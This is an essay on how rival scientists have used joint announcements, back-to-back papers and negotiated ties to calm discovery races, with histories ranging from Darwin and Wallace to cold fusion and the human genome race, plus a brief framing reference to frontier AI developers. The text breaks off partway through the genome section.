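# Joint announcements and simultaneous publication as ways to calm discovery races

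## Why scientists race, and what an agreed tie changes

In a discovery race, two or more teams work towards the same result and compete to report it first. The winner gets priority, the recognition for making a discovery first. A team that publishes first has scooped its rivals, who may receive little credit even if they reached the same result through equally good work. Most races run until one team publishes, but occasionally the rivals agree beforehand to an arranged tie, in which they count as having finished together whatever the true order. They might publish their papers side by side, hold a joint press conference, or set a date before which no team announces the result.

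Examples of joint announcements and simultaneous publication go back to 1858, and most come from the natural sciences. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now race one another in a similar way. They compete to get results first and to reach capability milestones, which are stated levels of ability that no AI system has reached before. Whether they could use the same arrangements depends partly on what made the older ones work, and therefore on why scientists race.

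### The priority rule

Credit for a scientific discovery goes to whoever makes it first, which philosophers call the priority rule. According to *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the first finder gains at the expense of everyone else pursuing the same goal, even those who had almost reached it. The microbiologists Casadevall and Fang point out in *Prisoner's science* (2023) that jobs, grants, trainees and laboratory space all follow credit. A gap of a few weeks can therefore matter for years.

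In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) argued that scientists feel strongly about priority because they learn to value both originality and humility. They want the world to know they came first, but are embarrassed to say so. Merton's rule of thumb was that a biography claiming its subject cared little about priority is likely to describe a quarrel over it not many pages later. One book on the surgeon William Halsted cites a description of him as indifferent to priority. About twenty pages later, it includes a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic "by about six years (or five)".

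*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* defends the priority rule as a way to spread effort across research programmes so that society benefits most. Because the rule rewards only the first to finish, scientists have to consider each programme's odds of success and how many people are already working on it. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) credits this defence to Michael Strevens and, before him, Philip Kitcher, but objects that it assumes findings will hold up when the work is repeated. If many do not, a second team that reaches the same answer has produced something useful, yet it gets almost no credit under the rule. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that the rule can also put some scientists at a disadvantage, because how it works depends on how news spreads through a scientific community.

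### Why rivals arrive together

Races are common because several scientists are often close to the same discovery. Merton argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem, whether because society needs an answer or because earlier research led there. Several people then find the same thing independently, which Merton called a multiple. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already compiled a list of some 150 multiples in 1922.

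In a 1961 paper, quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception, and usually means that the others stopped when they heard the news. Merton also argued that scientists who worry so much about priority must believe somebody else is about to make the same discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

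That seems too strong as a general law. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of multiples show that independent discoveries can happen, but not how often. Merton also saw part of this difficulty, since historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed. The weaker claim, that near-ties are a normal risk in busy fields, is enough to explain why races happen, and it has probably become truer with time. The biologists Vale and Hyman observe that many more scientists now read the same information and pursue the same fairly obvious next questions, so competition arises more often. When two teams share a literature and instruments, the gap between them may be due more to a broken machine or a slow referee than to merit.

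### What racing does to the work

Suppose a team in Lyon has found how a common virus enters human cells. It wants three more months for control experiments to rule out other explanations of its data. Then it hears at a conference that a team in Osaka is working on the same question. The Lyon team does not know how far the Osaka team has got, and if it waits, it may lose credit for the discovery. So it publishes in two weeks, without the controls.

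The neuroscientist Marder (2017), in *Beyond scoops to best practices*, writes that many of her colleagues know researchers who have done this. Merton listed premature publication among the normal responses to the reward system of science, alongside secretiveness early in a project. A team can do both, hiding its work while a rival could still use it, then releasing it early once the rival looks close. Casadevall and Fang add that conferences suffer because speakers who fear a competitor in the audience present work they have already published or are about to publish.

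Complaints about scientific competition go back at least to 1828, when followers of the social theorist Saint-Simon, quoted by Merton, wrote that fear of a possible competitor made the man of science work in haste and isolation when he needed deliberation and help from others. When James Watson's memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure appeared in 1968, some readers took its open rivalry as a sign of a new kind of scientist. Merton (1968) dismissed that idea as a myth in *Behavior patterns of scientists*.

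A race can also push a team to publish its work in pieces. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) describes a model by Boyer in which a team with a partial result must choose between publishing it for some credit now and withholding it to keep its lead on the full result. If the risk of losing the race is high enough, the team publishes the partial result.

The hardest case is a result that somebody would rather delay or not publish at all. Suppose Lyon's finding could also help someone make the virus more infectious. Lyon could withhold it, but Osaka would publish the same dangerous detail when it finished its own work, and would take the credit. Both teams would have to withhold the result to delay it any longer, and each has reason to doubt that the other will.

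Casadevall and Fang analyse the fear of being scooped as a prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs they give describe what game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In Casadevall and Fang's version, two suspects who both stay silent go free, a suspect who confesses serves five years, and one who stays silent while the other confesses serves ten. A suspect who felt sure of the other's silence would therefore stay silent too, so trust is enough for them to cooperate.

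If Lyon and Osaka would each prefer a shared discovery to a solo win, a telephone call may settle the matter. But if each would still rather win alone, the call mostly prompts the rival to hurry, and they need a reason to keep any agreement they make. Casadevall and Fang expect the norms of science to provide one, since a scientist who breaks them loses standing with colleagues. This is plausible in a small field where everyone will meet again, but less so between strangers or where the prize is very large.

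### Five devices

Rivals who do agree can divide credit, publicity, timing or data, and they have several ways of going about it.

Back-to-back papers are separate papers by rival teams on the same finding, published by agreement either next to each other in one journal or on the same day in different journals. Lyon and Osaka would share the timing and most of the publicity, while each kept its own data, authors and version of the claim. Readers would also gain a check on the finding. PLOS Biology's *The importance of being second* (2018) makes the general point that two groups who find the same thing in parallel raise confidence in it, though Merton noted that independent teams have on occasion made the same error. The arrangement doesn't settle whose evidence is better or who had the idea first, and later authors can still cite only one of the pair.

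In a joint announcement, rivals report their separate results at one public event or in one statement, whether or not they have worked together. This divides the publicity but little else. One team may have a finished paper and the other a promising draft, and the audience at a press conference can't easily tell the difference. The contest over the science can therefore resume the next day, when people ask to see the data.

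Lyon and Osaka could instead write one paper together. Casadevall and Fang think a combined paper would be stronger than two separate ones, but explain that few teams choose this because young scientists need first-author papers to get jobs and grants, and a paper has few first-author positions. Pooling the data replaces the laboratories' dispute over priority with one over author order. It also reduces the independence that made two results worth more than one, because the teams are now jointly responsible for a single analysis.

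A journal can also accept a paper, record the day it arrived, and publish it later. This lets a team claim a result before disclosing it. Lyon would publish later but keep its priority, and would share the credit only if Osaka negotiated for it. If every team that knows the result accepts the same later date, that date is an embargo. Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, also time-stamp a result, as Nature Communications' *Strength in numbers* (2020) observes, but only by making it public. Casadevall and Fang warn that a competitor may read the preprint and speed up. Preprints are also no use for a result that is dangerous to disclose. Recording the arrival date causes a different problem, because a rival who doesn't know about the paper may independently reach the same result during the delay. That rival may also question whether the paper contained the whole result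 when it arrived.

Finally, rivals can agree after the race on how to share the credit, for instance by calling each other co-discoverers. Such an agreement comes too late to prevent skipped controls or months of secrecy, and it does not bind prize committees or textbook writers.

Several journals have adopted policies that make coming second less painful. *PLOS Biology* will consider a paper that confirms or extends a recently published study, and *Nature Communications* disregards competing work that appears while it has a paper under review. *Creating a smoother path to scientific publication* describes a similar policy at *Molecular Oncology*. The great advantage of these policies over joint announcements and simultaneous publication is that rivals don't have to agree to anything, but the first paper to appear still has priority. The policies may also correct exaggerated fears, since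 *Nature Communications* notes that people can overestimate the long-term penalty for coming second.

### A late tie and an early promise

If Lyon and Osaka agree to a tie when both are nearly done, they no longer have to rush the final stage. Each can finish its controls, because finishing a day earlier brings no extra credit. If the teams are level and sharing does not shrink the total credit, neither loses on average, because half the credit for certain is worth as much as an even chance of all of it. But the agreement comes too late to change whether they entered the race, how hard they chose to work, or how secretive they were in the years before it.

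A tie promised at the start differs from one agreed later, although people often treat them as the same. If everyone knew in advance that any team finishing within six months of the first would share the credit equally, teams already in the race would have less reason to cut corners. They would also have less reason to hurry at any point, which is helpful if the result is dangerous but harmful if it is a cure.

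An agreed tie could also change which teams join the race, though it is hard to predict how. In the model of *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, scientists choose whether to give up the rewards of their everyday research to race for one important problem, and what each stands to gain depends on how many others join. A promised tie makes joining safer for a middling team, which now needs only to come close. It reduces the prize for the strongest team, so that team might prefer to work on something else. If enough teams stay away, the discovery may no longer be inevitable, since, as Merton pointed out, nobody knows how many competent people a hard problem needs. In the same model, even a practice that looks cooperative, the open publication of partial results, can delay the solution of important problems and leave society worse off.

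These are inferences from models of reward, not measurements of what promised ties do. Even a good record of ties agreed late in a race would therefore be little evidence about whether an early promise slows one. But if a field splits the credit for near-ties often enough, newcomers will start to count on it, and the habit will then act as an early promise.

### What to ask of each case

It is more useful to know who brokered an arranged tie than how generous the rivals were, though accounts tend to dwell on their generosity, which may well have been real. A broker is a third party, such as a friend, an editor or a government, whom the rivals trust to negotiate or enforce the tie. Some ties have no broker, so one rival has to make the first call and reveal that it has something to announce.

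Before agreeing to a tie, each team needs a way to check that the other is equally close to finishing, because a team that is six months behind gains a great deal by saying that it is nearly finished. Each could ask to see the other's result, but a team that shows its result to a rival has given that result away. If the teams can find a broker who can see both results without passing either on, that solves the problem.

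Agreements also differ in how the publication date is enforced. An editor who controls the printing of both papers can enforce it directly. Two laboratories with separate press offices have only each other's word, backed by whatever reputation or future help they stand to lose by breaking it.

An agreed tie can also affect teams outside the agreement, or be upset by them. A third team in Nairobi, unaware of the pact, may publish first and break the tie, or may finish level with the others and find that they have already been named as the two discoverers. The teams left out are unlikely to be a random sample. *An Editor's rave review*, a scientist's tribute to the editor of *Genes & Development*, describes well-connected authors who learn of a competing paper and persuade some journals to speed up their own, a tactic that works only for "the well-heeled labs". The same connections would help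 a laboratory get invited to join a tie.

After an agreed tie, some rivals go on to share data and students. Others get along for a day and then spend years disputing who was really first, though the tie may still have given them time to run the missing controls.

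## Ties arranged by friends, editors and rivals, 1858 to 1989

### Darwin and Wallace

Two brokers arranged one of the best-known ties, and one of the rivals learned of it only afterwards. By 1858 Charles Darwin had worked for about twenty years on natural selection, the theory that species change because individuals with useful variations leave more offspring, but he had published none of it. In June he received an essay outlining much the same theory from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist collecting specimens in what is now Indonesia. Wallace had not asked him to publish it. Darwin still told the geologist Charles Lyell, in a letter of 18 June, that he would offer to send it to a journal, although his own originality would then be "smashed".

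A week later, on 25 June, Darwin was less resigned. He admitted to Lyell that he would now be very glad to publish a dozen pages of his own, but could not persuade himself that this was honourable, because he had planned no such sketch until Wallace's essay came. He could at least prove that he had taken nothing from Wallace, because the botanist Joseph Hooker had read a long sketch of the theory that Darwin had copied out in 1844, and Darwin had sent a short outline to the American botanist Asa Gray in 1857. In a postscript the next day, he imagined Wallace asking whether it was fair for Darwin to take advantage of ideas Wallace had sent him freely, and so stop Wallace from publishing first. He asked Lyell to decide the matter as a Lord Chancellor would.

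Lyell and Hooker then took over. Darwin's baby son died on 28 June, probably of scarlet fever, and the following night Darwin sent Hooker the papers with a note calling it "miserable in me to care at all about priority". He enclosed the 1844 sketch only so that Hooker would see his own handwriting on it and know he had read it. Lyell and Hooker could therefore check Darwin's claim against their own memories and a marked manuscript, which few later brokers have been able to do.

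The Linnean Society of London, a natural history society, had postponed part of its last meeting of the season after a former president died, and its extra meeting on 1 July also gave Hooker and Lyell a convenient date. They submitted three items: extracts from Darwin's 1844 sketch, an abstract of his letter to Gray, and Wallace's essay. According to *Further details concerning the Darwin–Wallace presentation to the Linnean Society in 1858*, the Society's ledger suggests that the papers arrived on the day of the meeting, a day later than historians had assumed. The fellows had no warning, since they did not usually receive an agenda in advance (Linnean Society's account for the 160th anniversary, 2018). Hooker later recalled that Lyell's approval "rather overawed the Fellows", who would otherwise have attacked the theory (quoted by the editors of Darwin's letter to Hooker of 5 July 1858).

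In their covering letter to the Linnean Society, Hooker and Lyell described the items as standing "in the order of their dates". They dated Darwin's first sketch of the theory to 1839 instead of 1842, and his letter to Gray to October 1857 instead of September, but neither mistake changed the order. Ranking the items by when each man had written down the idea favoured Darwin. Wallace would have come first if they had gone by completeness, since his essay was the only item they presented whole. Darwin told Hooker in a letter of 13 July 1858 that he had expected his own pieces to be only an appendix to Wallace's paper.

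The covering letter also falsely claimed that both authors had placed their papers "unreservedly" in the brokers' hands. Wallace was on the other side of the world and had sent his essay for Darwin and Lyell to read. A few lines later, Hooker and Lyell reported that Darwin had proposed to obtain Wallace's consent to publication, so they must have known that nobody had it yet.

Asking Wallace would have taken about six months. Darwin posted Hooker's explanation to him on 13 July, and Wallace's answer reached Darwin around 22 January. Lyell and Hooker named no third naturalist who might have published during such a delay. The reason they gave for publishing was that readers should have the main results while they waited for Darwin's big book.

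### Whether it was fair to Wallace

Wallace was delighted, and in a letter to Hooker on 6 October 1858 he called himself "a favoured party", because the usual practice was to give all the merit to the first discoverer and little or none to anyone who reached the same result independently "a few years or a few hours later". He added that it would have pained him if Darwin had published Wallace's essay without including Darwin's own much earlier work. On 23 January 1859 Darwin told Hooker that he had never felt very sure what Wallace would say, and Hooker replied that he was "very greatly relieved".

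Their relief suggests that all three knew they had taken a liberty. Wallace's thanks are good evidence that he didn't feel robbed, but they don't amount to consent. He was thanking two of the most eminent naturalists in England for something already in print, and he looked forward to their "acquaintance and assistance" when he came home, as he told his mother in a letter quoted in *A.R. Wallace in the light of historical method* (van Wyhe, 2020).

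For decades people saw the joint publication of Darwin's and Wallace's work as a credit to everyone involved. In 1908 the president of the Linnean Society praised it as "a generous rivalry". Van Wyhe traces the complaint about Wallace's lack of consent to a 1968 article by Beddall, and by 1980 the journalist Arnold Brackman was alleging a conspiracy to rob Wallace of his priority. Van Wyhe thinks the critics apply modern rules to a Victorian case. He argues that, by the conventions of the time, a recipient could publish an essay unless its author had marked it private. Victorians also recognised at least three kinds of priority: conceiving an idea first, telling colleagues first, and publishing first. Darwin already had the first two, and he shared the third with Wallace under the arrangement.

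Smith, Beccaloni and colleagues (2020), in *Discussion on ‘A. R. Wallace in the light of historical method’*, reply that the customs of the day do not settle whether the brokers treated Wallace well. His essay had prompted the arrangement, but the brokers had not consulted him, and he later complained in print at least five times that he had never had the chance to check the proofs. Smith and colleagues conclude that one may still believe "something unseemly took place".

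A separate dispute concerns whether Darwin kept Wallace's essay for a fortnight and borrowed from it before telling Lyell. Van Wyhe and Kees Rookmaaker reconstructed the essay's route from the sailing schedules of mail boats. As Scientific American reported in *Shipping Timetables Debunk Darwin Plagiarism Accusations*, they concluded that it could not have left before about 5 April, which fits the date Darwin gave for its arrival. Smith (2016) argues that Wallace probably posted it in March, but notes the lack of solid evidence that Darwin took anything. The dispute matters less to the fairness of the tie than it might seem, because the items Lyell and Hooker chose for Darwin dated from 1844 and 1857, before Wallace wrote his essay.

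The harder criticism to answer is that both brokers were Darwin's friends and nobody spoke for Wallace. Darwin insisted to Wallace, in a letter of 25 January 1859, that he had "absolutely nothing whatever to do" with leading them to their decision. That is true only in a narrow sense, because he had taken the problem to two people who had urged him for years to publish, told them how much he wanted to publish, and sent them the documents they needed. A neutral broker would probably have reached about the same result, since Darwin's evidence was good and Wallace's whole essay was printed. But a neutral broker would have asked Wallace, or at least would not have implied to the Society that he had agreed.

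The tie did not produce equal credit either. Van Wyhe notes that few people knew the joint papers, while Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published the following year, became famous everywhere. Darwin told Wallace that he might never have completed his larger work without Wallace and the two brokers. The arrangement therefore gave Darwin, who had stood to lose his priority, a shared date, a record of his earlier thinking and the push he needed to write the book that won him most of the credit.

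### Three papers on DNA

More people oversaw the tie of 1953. At Cambridge, James Watson and Francis Crick were building models to work out the structure of DNA, the molecule that carries genes. At King's College London, Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin were studying it separately with X-rays, and they got on badly. Watson and Crick arrived at the double helix at the end of February. Franklin was close behind on part of it. According to Elkin (2003), in *Rosalind Franklin and the Double Helix*, she polished a draft on 17 March with her own conclusions about the double-helical backbone. She had not yet worked out how the chemical bases inside it pair up, which allows the molecule to copy itself.

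Wilkins received Watson and Crick's manuscript the next day. He wrote back to Crick, calling the pair "a couple of old rogues", and, according to King's College London's catalogue entry for the letter, told him that the King's group meant to publish in the same issue of *Nature*. He added that Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling would have a paper there too. The people who had just lost the race were thus the ones who asked for a tie. They could do so because Watson and Crick's model could look convincing and still be wrong, and the King's group had the best X-ray evidence to support it.

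Klug writes in *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix* that King's and Cambridge agreed to publish separately. The Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, adds in *Some of these are given in the following communications* that the authors, their laboratory chiefs and the editors of *Nature* all agreed to put the three papers in one issue. In an undated postcard in the Wellcome Collection, Wilkins assured Crick that everything was safe with Gale, one of the editors, who might be able to get it in on 25 April. Gale did, and neither laboratory had to trust the other about the date.

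The laboratories also showed each other their drafts, and Wilkins suggested changes to Watson and Crick's text. Watson had worried that the structure might be wrong, and Klug reports that when Watson and Crick sent their first draft to King's, they had little idea how strongly the X-ray evidence supported it. Seeing the King's papers made them confident enough to write a second article, published in *Nature* on 30 May, explaining how the molecule might copy itself. The tie improved the science, because rivals who were hiding their drafts could not have helped each other in this way.

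### How the order shaped the credit

*Nature* printed Watson and Crick's model first, then the paper by Wilkins and his colleagues, and Franklin and Gosling's last. This order was logical, since the proposed structure came before the measurements that supported it. But Elkin argues that, partly because of its position, Franklin's paper seemed merely to support the model, when Watson and Crick had used her results to build it. Watson and Crick (1953) did not correct this impression in their acknowledgement, where they wrote that they had been "stimulated by a knowledge of the general nature" of unpublished results from Wilkins, Franklin and others at King's. In an earlier draft, according to the National Library of Medicine's note on the manuscript, they had credited Wilkins by name and left Franklin among his unnamed co-workers.

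How much Watson and Crick owed Franklin is still in dispute. In Watson's 1968 memoir, the decisive moment came when Wilkins showed him Photograph 51, an X-ray photograph from Franklin's work. The historians Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort reassessed this account in *Nature* in 2023, using an unpublished article that the journalist Joan Bruce had drafted for *Time* in 1953 and an overlooked letter from one of Franklin's colleagues to Crick. *Rosalind Franklin’s role revealed on the 70th anniversary* (Highfield, 2023) sets out their case. Cobb and Comfort think the photograph mattered much less than other data from King's, including an informal report on its work that Crick's supervisor, Max Perutz, had received on an official visit and passed on. They see no theft in this, and they call Franklin "an equal contributor" to the solution.

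Cobb (2025) goes further in *Crick and Watson Did Not Steal Franklin's Data*, writing that the breakthrough itself used none of Franklin's data and came from a month of moving cardboard shapes around, and that she had suggested that Crick ask a colleague about the report. This is hard to reconcile with Klug, who quotes Crick and Watson's 1954 admission that without the King's data their structure would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible". The two accounts may describe different steps. According to Klug, the report gave Crick the molecule's symmetry, and therefore the direction in which its two chains run, and Watson later found the base pairing by fitting shapes together. If so, Franklin's measurements contributed to the backbone but not to the base pairing.

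This limits what the three papers proved, because a measurement that helped to build a model can't be a fully independent test of it. Readers in April 1953 had no way to know how far this applied. Wilkins and his group spent about seven more years testing the structure with better photographs.

The order of the papers in *Nature* was probably not the main reason Franklin's credit faded. Two months after they appeared, an exhibit at the Royal Society presented the double helix as the joint work of King's and Cambridge, with Franklin as lead author. Scientists who had seen the papers in print could evidently still treat the discovery as shared. Cobb attributes this to the low stakes, since it was not yet clear that DNA carried the genes of all living things. The stakes rose later, after Franklin had died in 1958 and could no longer claim her part. In 1962 Wilkins shared the Nobel Prize with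 Watson and Crick, even though his paper had also followed theirs in the issue. But the order did leave a misleading record of who had depended on whom, and after Franklin's death people had that record to go by.

### A telephone call and a chance meeting

By the 1970s rivals were using back-to-back papers with far less negotiation than in 1953. In 1970 most biologists thought that genetic information passed from DNA to RNA, a related molecule, and never the other way. Howard Temin of the University of Wisconsin had argued since the early 1960s that certain tumour viruses, whose genes are made of RNA, copy those genes into DNA inside the cell, but few believed him. In the spring of 1970 he and Satoshi Mizutani found the enzyme that does this copying, now called reverse transcriptase, in virus particles. David Baltimore at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) independently found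 it in a different virus.

Temin described his result at a cancer congress in Houston in late May. Baltimore, who had not heard the talk, telephoned to tell him about the enzyme and learned that Temin had found it too. *Nature* received Baltimore's paper on 2 June and Temin and Mizutani's on 15 June, and printed them one after the other on 27 June. Baltimore could have claimed priority because he submitted thirteen days earlier, but Temin had already presented his result in public and had defended the idea for years when it was unpopular. They shared the Nobel Prize in 1975 with Renato Dulbecco, who also specialised in tumour viruses, and their papers have usually been cited together ever since.

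The call was safe because both teams had finished their experiments, so neither could use the news to catch up. The experiments were also short enough that other laboratories could soon repeat them. An editor only had to print one paper beside another that had arrived a little earlier.

Four years later two groups of physicists tied almost by accident. Samuel Ting of MIT led a group at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that fired protons at a beryllium target and counted the pairs of electrons and positrons produced. By the early autumn of 1974 the group had a sharp peak that pointed to a new particle, about three times as heavy as a proton. Ting told very few people and kept checking. At the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California, Burton Richter's group was colliding electrons with positrons and had noticed some odd readings at about the same energy. The group looked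 again more closely on the weekend of 9 and 10 November and found an enormous peak.

Ting had already planned to be in Stanford that Monday for a committee meeting. He and Richter met in the morning and found that they had made the same discovery. Physicists at the laboratory heard about both results that day. *Physical Review Letters* received the paper from Ting's group on 12 November and the one from Richter's on 13 November, and published them together on 2 December. A third paper, from a laboratory at Frascati in Italy, followed them in the same issue. Ting's group had telephoned the Italians with the news, who then ran their accelerator slightly past its design limit to see the particle.

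The two groups had found the same mass by opposite methods, one making the particle in violent collisions and the other tuning a machine to its exact energy, so nobody had to judge whether their claims were equally good. Ting called the particle J and Richter's group called it psi. Neither would give way, so physicists still call it the J/psi. Ting and Richter shared the Nobel Prize in 1976.

The tie did not prevent the weeks of secrecy before it. Ting had held his result back to make sure of it, as a careful scientist should, and he nearly lost all credit for the discovery. If Richter's group had taken its closer look a month earlier, Ting would probably have heard about the particle from a colleague. Some physicists also suspected that the Stanford group had learned where to look from Brookhaven rumours, which its members denied. A shared date does not remove such suspicions, although in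 this case both sides received enough recognition that neither had much to gain by pursuing them.

### Cold fusion, March 1989

Cold fusion is the best-known case of an agreed tie that collapsed. Nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, powers the sun and normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton believed they had produced it in a laboratory jar. They used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of the ordinary kind. Palladium soaks up deuterium, and they thought the nuclei were fusing inside the metal because the apparatus seemed to give off more heat than the current could explain.

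Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, less than an hour's drive to the south, was running similar experiments. He was looking for neutrons, which fusion should release, and thought he had detected a very small number. His effect, if real, would interest physicists and perhaps geologists but be useless as a source of power, whereas the one Pons and Fleischmann claimed might one day replace oil if they were right.

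The rivals learned of each other in the autumn of 1988, when the US Department of Energy asked Jones to review a funding proposal by Pons and Fleischmann. Jones told the department that he was doing similar work, and the two groups then made contact. To Pons and Fleischmann, a stranger had read their confidential plans and then turned out to be a competitor. Jones pointed to laboratory notebooks showing that he had worked on the idea in 1986, before he saw the proposal. The notebooks were good evidence, but they came from Jones, and no one whom both sides trusted had examined them beforehand, the way Hooker had examined Darwin's sketch.

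In February 1989 Pons and Fleischmann visited Jones's laboratory. Jones intended to present his neutron results at a meeting of the American Physical Society in May. Pons and Fleischmann wanted many more months for experiments and asked him to wait, but he would not delay that long. On 6 March the presidents of the two universities met with the scientists. They left with an understanding that both teams would send papers to *Nature* on the same day, 24 March. Representatives would meet at the Federal Express office at Salt Lake City airport and send the two envelopes together.

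The agreement with Jones lasted less than three weeks. Without telling him, Pons and Fleischmann sent a paper to the *Journal of Electroanalytical Chemistry*, which received it on 13 March. The University of Utah applied for patents, then called a press conference for 23 March, the day before the planned meeting at the airport. At the press conference, Pons and Fleischmann announced that they had achieved sustained fusion at room temperature. Jones heard what was happening and faxed his own paper to *Nature* that day, and the joint trip to the airport never took place.

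Each side thought the other had behaved badly. Jones and his university said that neither team was supposed to go public before the joint submission, and that Utah had broken this understanding with its press conference and a secret paper in another journal. Utah said that the agreement covered only the papers for *Nature*, that it had never promised to keep quiet in front of reporters, and that its scientists were still prepared to send their manuscript on the 24th. It also said that Jones had forced everyone to hurry by planning to speak in May, and that he had sent his paper early. Both accounts are possible because the two sides never signed written terms. Still, Utah's is difficult to accept, because there is little point in submitting papers simultaneously if one side can announce the results the day before.

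Patents caused much of the damage. Two teams can share scientific recognition, but a patent gives its owner the right to exclude others, so Utah's lawyers had to treat Jones as a rival claimant. In many countries, inventors also lose the right to a patent if their idea becomes public before they apply. Each week that Utah waited, Jones's talk or a leak could therefore have weakened a claim that the university believed might be worth billions of dollars. Once the university had filed its applications, it had much less to fear from publicity and a strong reason to seek it.

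The universities could not act as brokers, because each president represented one of the competitors. The Department of Energy knew about both projects but had no authority over when anyone published. *Nature* might have held the papers for a common publication date, as it had in 1953, but the plan relied on the rivals to keep their agreement until the papers arrived. A team that broke the agreement faced no penalty except the other team's anger, and neither depended on the other for future data or help, as Watson and Crick had depended on King's for its photographs. Pons and Fleischmann wanted only Jones's silence, which they no longer needed after 23 March.

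Laboratories around the world tried to repeat Pons and Fleischmann's experiment, and most found no excess heat and no convincing sign of fusion. *Nature* published Jones's paper on 27 April, but Pons and Fleischmann withdrew theirs after the referees asked for more information. By November a panel for the Department of Energy had found no persuasive evidence that the reported heat came from a nuclear process.

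The agreed tie might have prevented some of the embarrassment, since referees would have seen the Utah claim before reporters did and could have asked for the missing controls, such as a thorough comparison with ordinary water. But an agreement to publish together can also make two weak results seem more credible than they are. If two neighbouring universities had announced room-temperature fusion on the same day, they would have seemed to confirm each other. Few people outside nuclear physics would have noticed that the two results were very different, and that Jones reported far too few neutrons to account for the heat that Pons and Fleischmann claimed.

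### The settlement over HIV

Two years earlier, the governments of France and the United States had tried to settle a discovery race after it had ended. In 1983 a team at the Pasteur Institute in Paris led by Luc Montagnier, with Françoise Barré-Sinoussi as first author, reported a new virus from a patient with swollen lymph nodes, an early sign of AIDS. In 1984 Robert Gallo's laboratory at the US National Cancer Institute published strong evidence that a virus of this kind caused AIDS, and grew enough of it for a blood test. Both sides applied for American patents on a test. The French filed first, but in 1985 the US patent office granted the patent to the Americans, and the Pasteur Institute sued that December.

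Jonas Salk, who had developed the first successful polio vaccine, mediated between the two camps. Neither side could easily dismiss his reputation, and he had no patent of his own at stake. On 31 March 1987 President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Jacques Chirac announced a settlement in Washington. The patents would name both countries' scientists as inventors of the test. Each side would keep 20 per cent of its royalties and pay the rest into a joint foundation, which would spend a share on AIDS research and divide the remainder equally between the two sides. As part of the settlement, Gallo and Montagnier also published an agreed chronology of the research in *Nature*.

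The agreement ended the lawsuit, and blood testing continued throughout. But the agreement could not settle what had happened in the laboratories, because it was still unclear why the two viruses were suspiciously alike. In 1991 genetic comparisons showed that the virus Gallo's laboratory had used for its test came from a sample sent by the Pasteur Institute, most likely through accidental contamination. The equal division now seemed to give the Americans too much. In 1994 the US National Institutes of Health acknowledged that its scientists had used the French virus to develop the test, and agreed to give the Pasteur Institute a larger share of the royalties.

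Unlike the royalties, which could be divided again when the facts changed, a Nobel Prize could not be renegotiated. In 2008 the Nobel Assembly at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm gave half of the prize in medicine to Montagnier and Barré-Sinoussi, the first author of the 1983 paper, for discovering HIV. The other half went to Harald zur Hausen for unrelated work on the viruses that cause cervical cancer. The rules allow no more than three winners, so this left no place for Gallo. The Assembly had never been a party to the 1987 agreement, which had presented Gallo and Montagnier as the two principal figures in the discovery.

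## The human genome truce, 1998 to 2004

France and the United States settled the HIV dispute after that race was over, but in 2000 the White House helped to arrange and celebrate a tie between two rival teams that had not yet finished sequencing the human genome. Sequencing it meant reading the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA in order. One team was the Human Genome Project, an international consortium of laboratories that began in 1990 with money from governments and, later, a British charity. The other was Celera Genomics, a company that the biologist Craig Venter set up in 1998 with about $300 million from Perkin-Elmer, a maker of sequencing machines.

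### Why the two sides could not merge

In 1996 the partners in the public project met in Bermuda and agreed to put their data in free public databases every 24 hours. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of this rule, quotes an earlier promise by two of the project's leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, to post any stretch of DNA longer than a thousand letters as soon as they had checked it. They were already doing this for the genome of a small worm.

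Celera planned to make money by selling subscriptions to its database. Venter said at first that it would release data every three months. When the public project objected, he replied that quarterly was "a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (quoted in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*). A merged database could not follow both policies, because free access would leave Celera with little to sell and restrictions would break the public scientists' own rule.

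The race was also lopsided. Celera could download the public data every night and add them to its own, while the public scientists could not see Celera's data. They could judge its progress only from its press releases.

Besides losing credit, the project's leaders feared that Congress would stop paying for work that Venter's company, Celera, promised to do faster and more cheaply. Celera might then end up with the only complete copy of the human genome. Sulston (2002), in *Rivals*, a chapter of the memoir *The Common Thread*, recalls the leaders gathering in "shock, anger and despair" four days after the news of the company. Lauren Linton, who managed a large sequencing centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, remembered in WHYY's *25 years later* (2025) that Venter told them they could sequence the mouse instead.

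The public project responded by speeding up. Early in 1999 its leaders decided to produce a rough "working draft" by spring 2000 and leave the careful finishing until later. They put most of the American money into a few large centres, which upset smaller American laboratories and partners abroad. André Rosenthal, who led the German work in Jena and had fought his own government over free data release, said the announcement gave the impression that his group was "not needed". Both sides bought the same new sequencing machines, at $300,000 each, from Celera's parent company, Perkin-Elmer. Sulston (2002), in *Playing Politics*, quotes Perkin-Elmer's chief executive, Tony White, as saying that the launch of Celera had "set off an arms race".

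### Two ways to shred a book

The machines could read only several hundred letters at a time, so both teams broke DNA into fragments, read them, and used the overlaps to put them back in order. The public project first cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters and mapped where each piece belonged, then broke up and reassembled the pieces one by one. Celera skipped the map and broke up the whole genome at once, a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing. This saved the work of mapping, but human DNA is full of near-identical repeats, which make it easy to join the wrong fragments.

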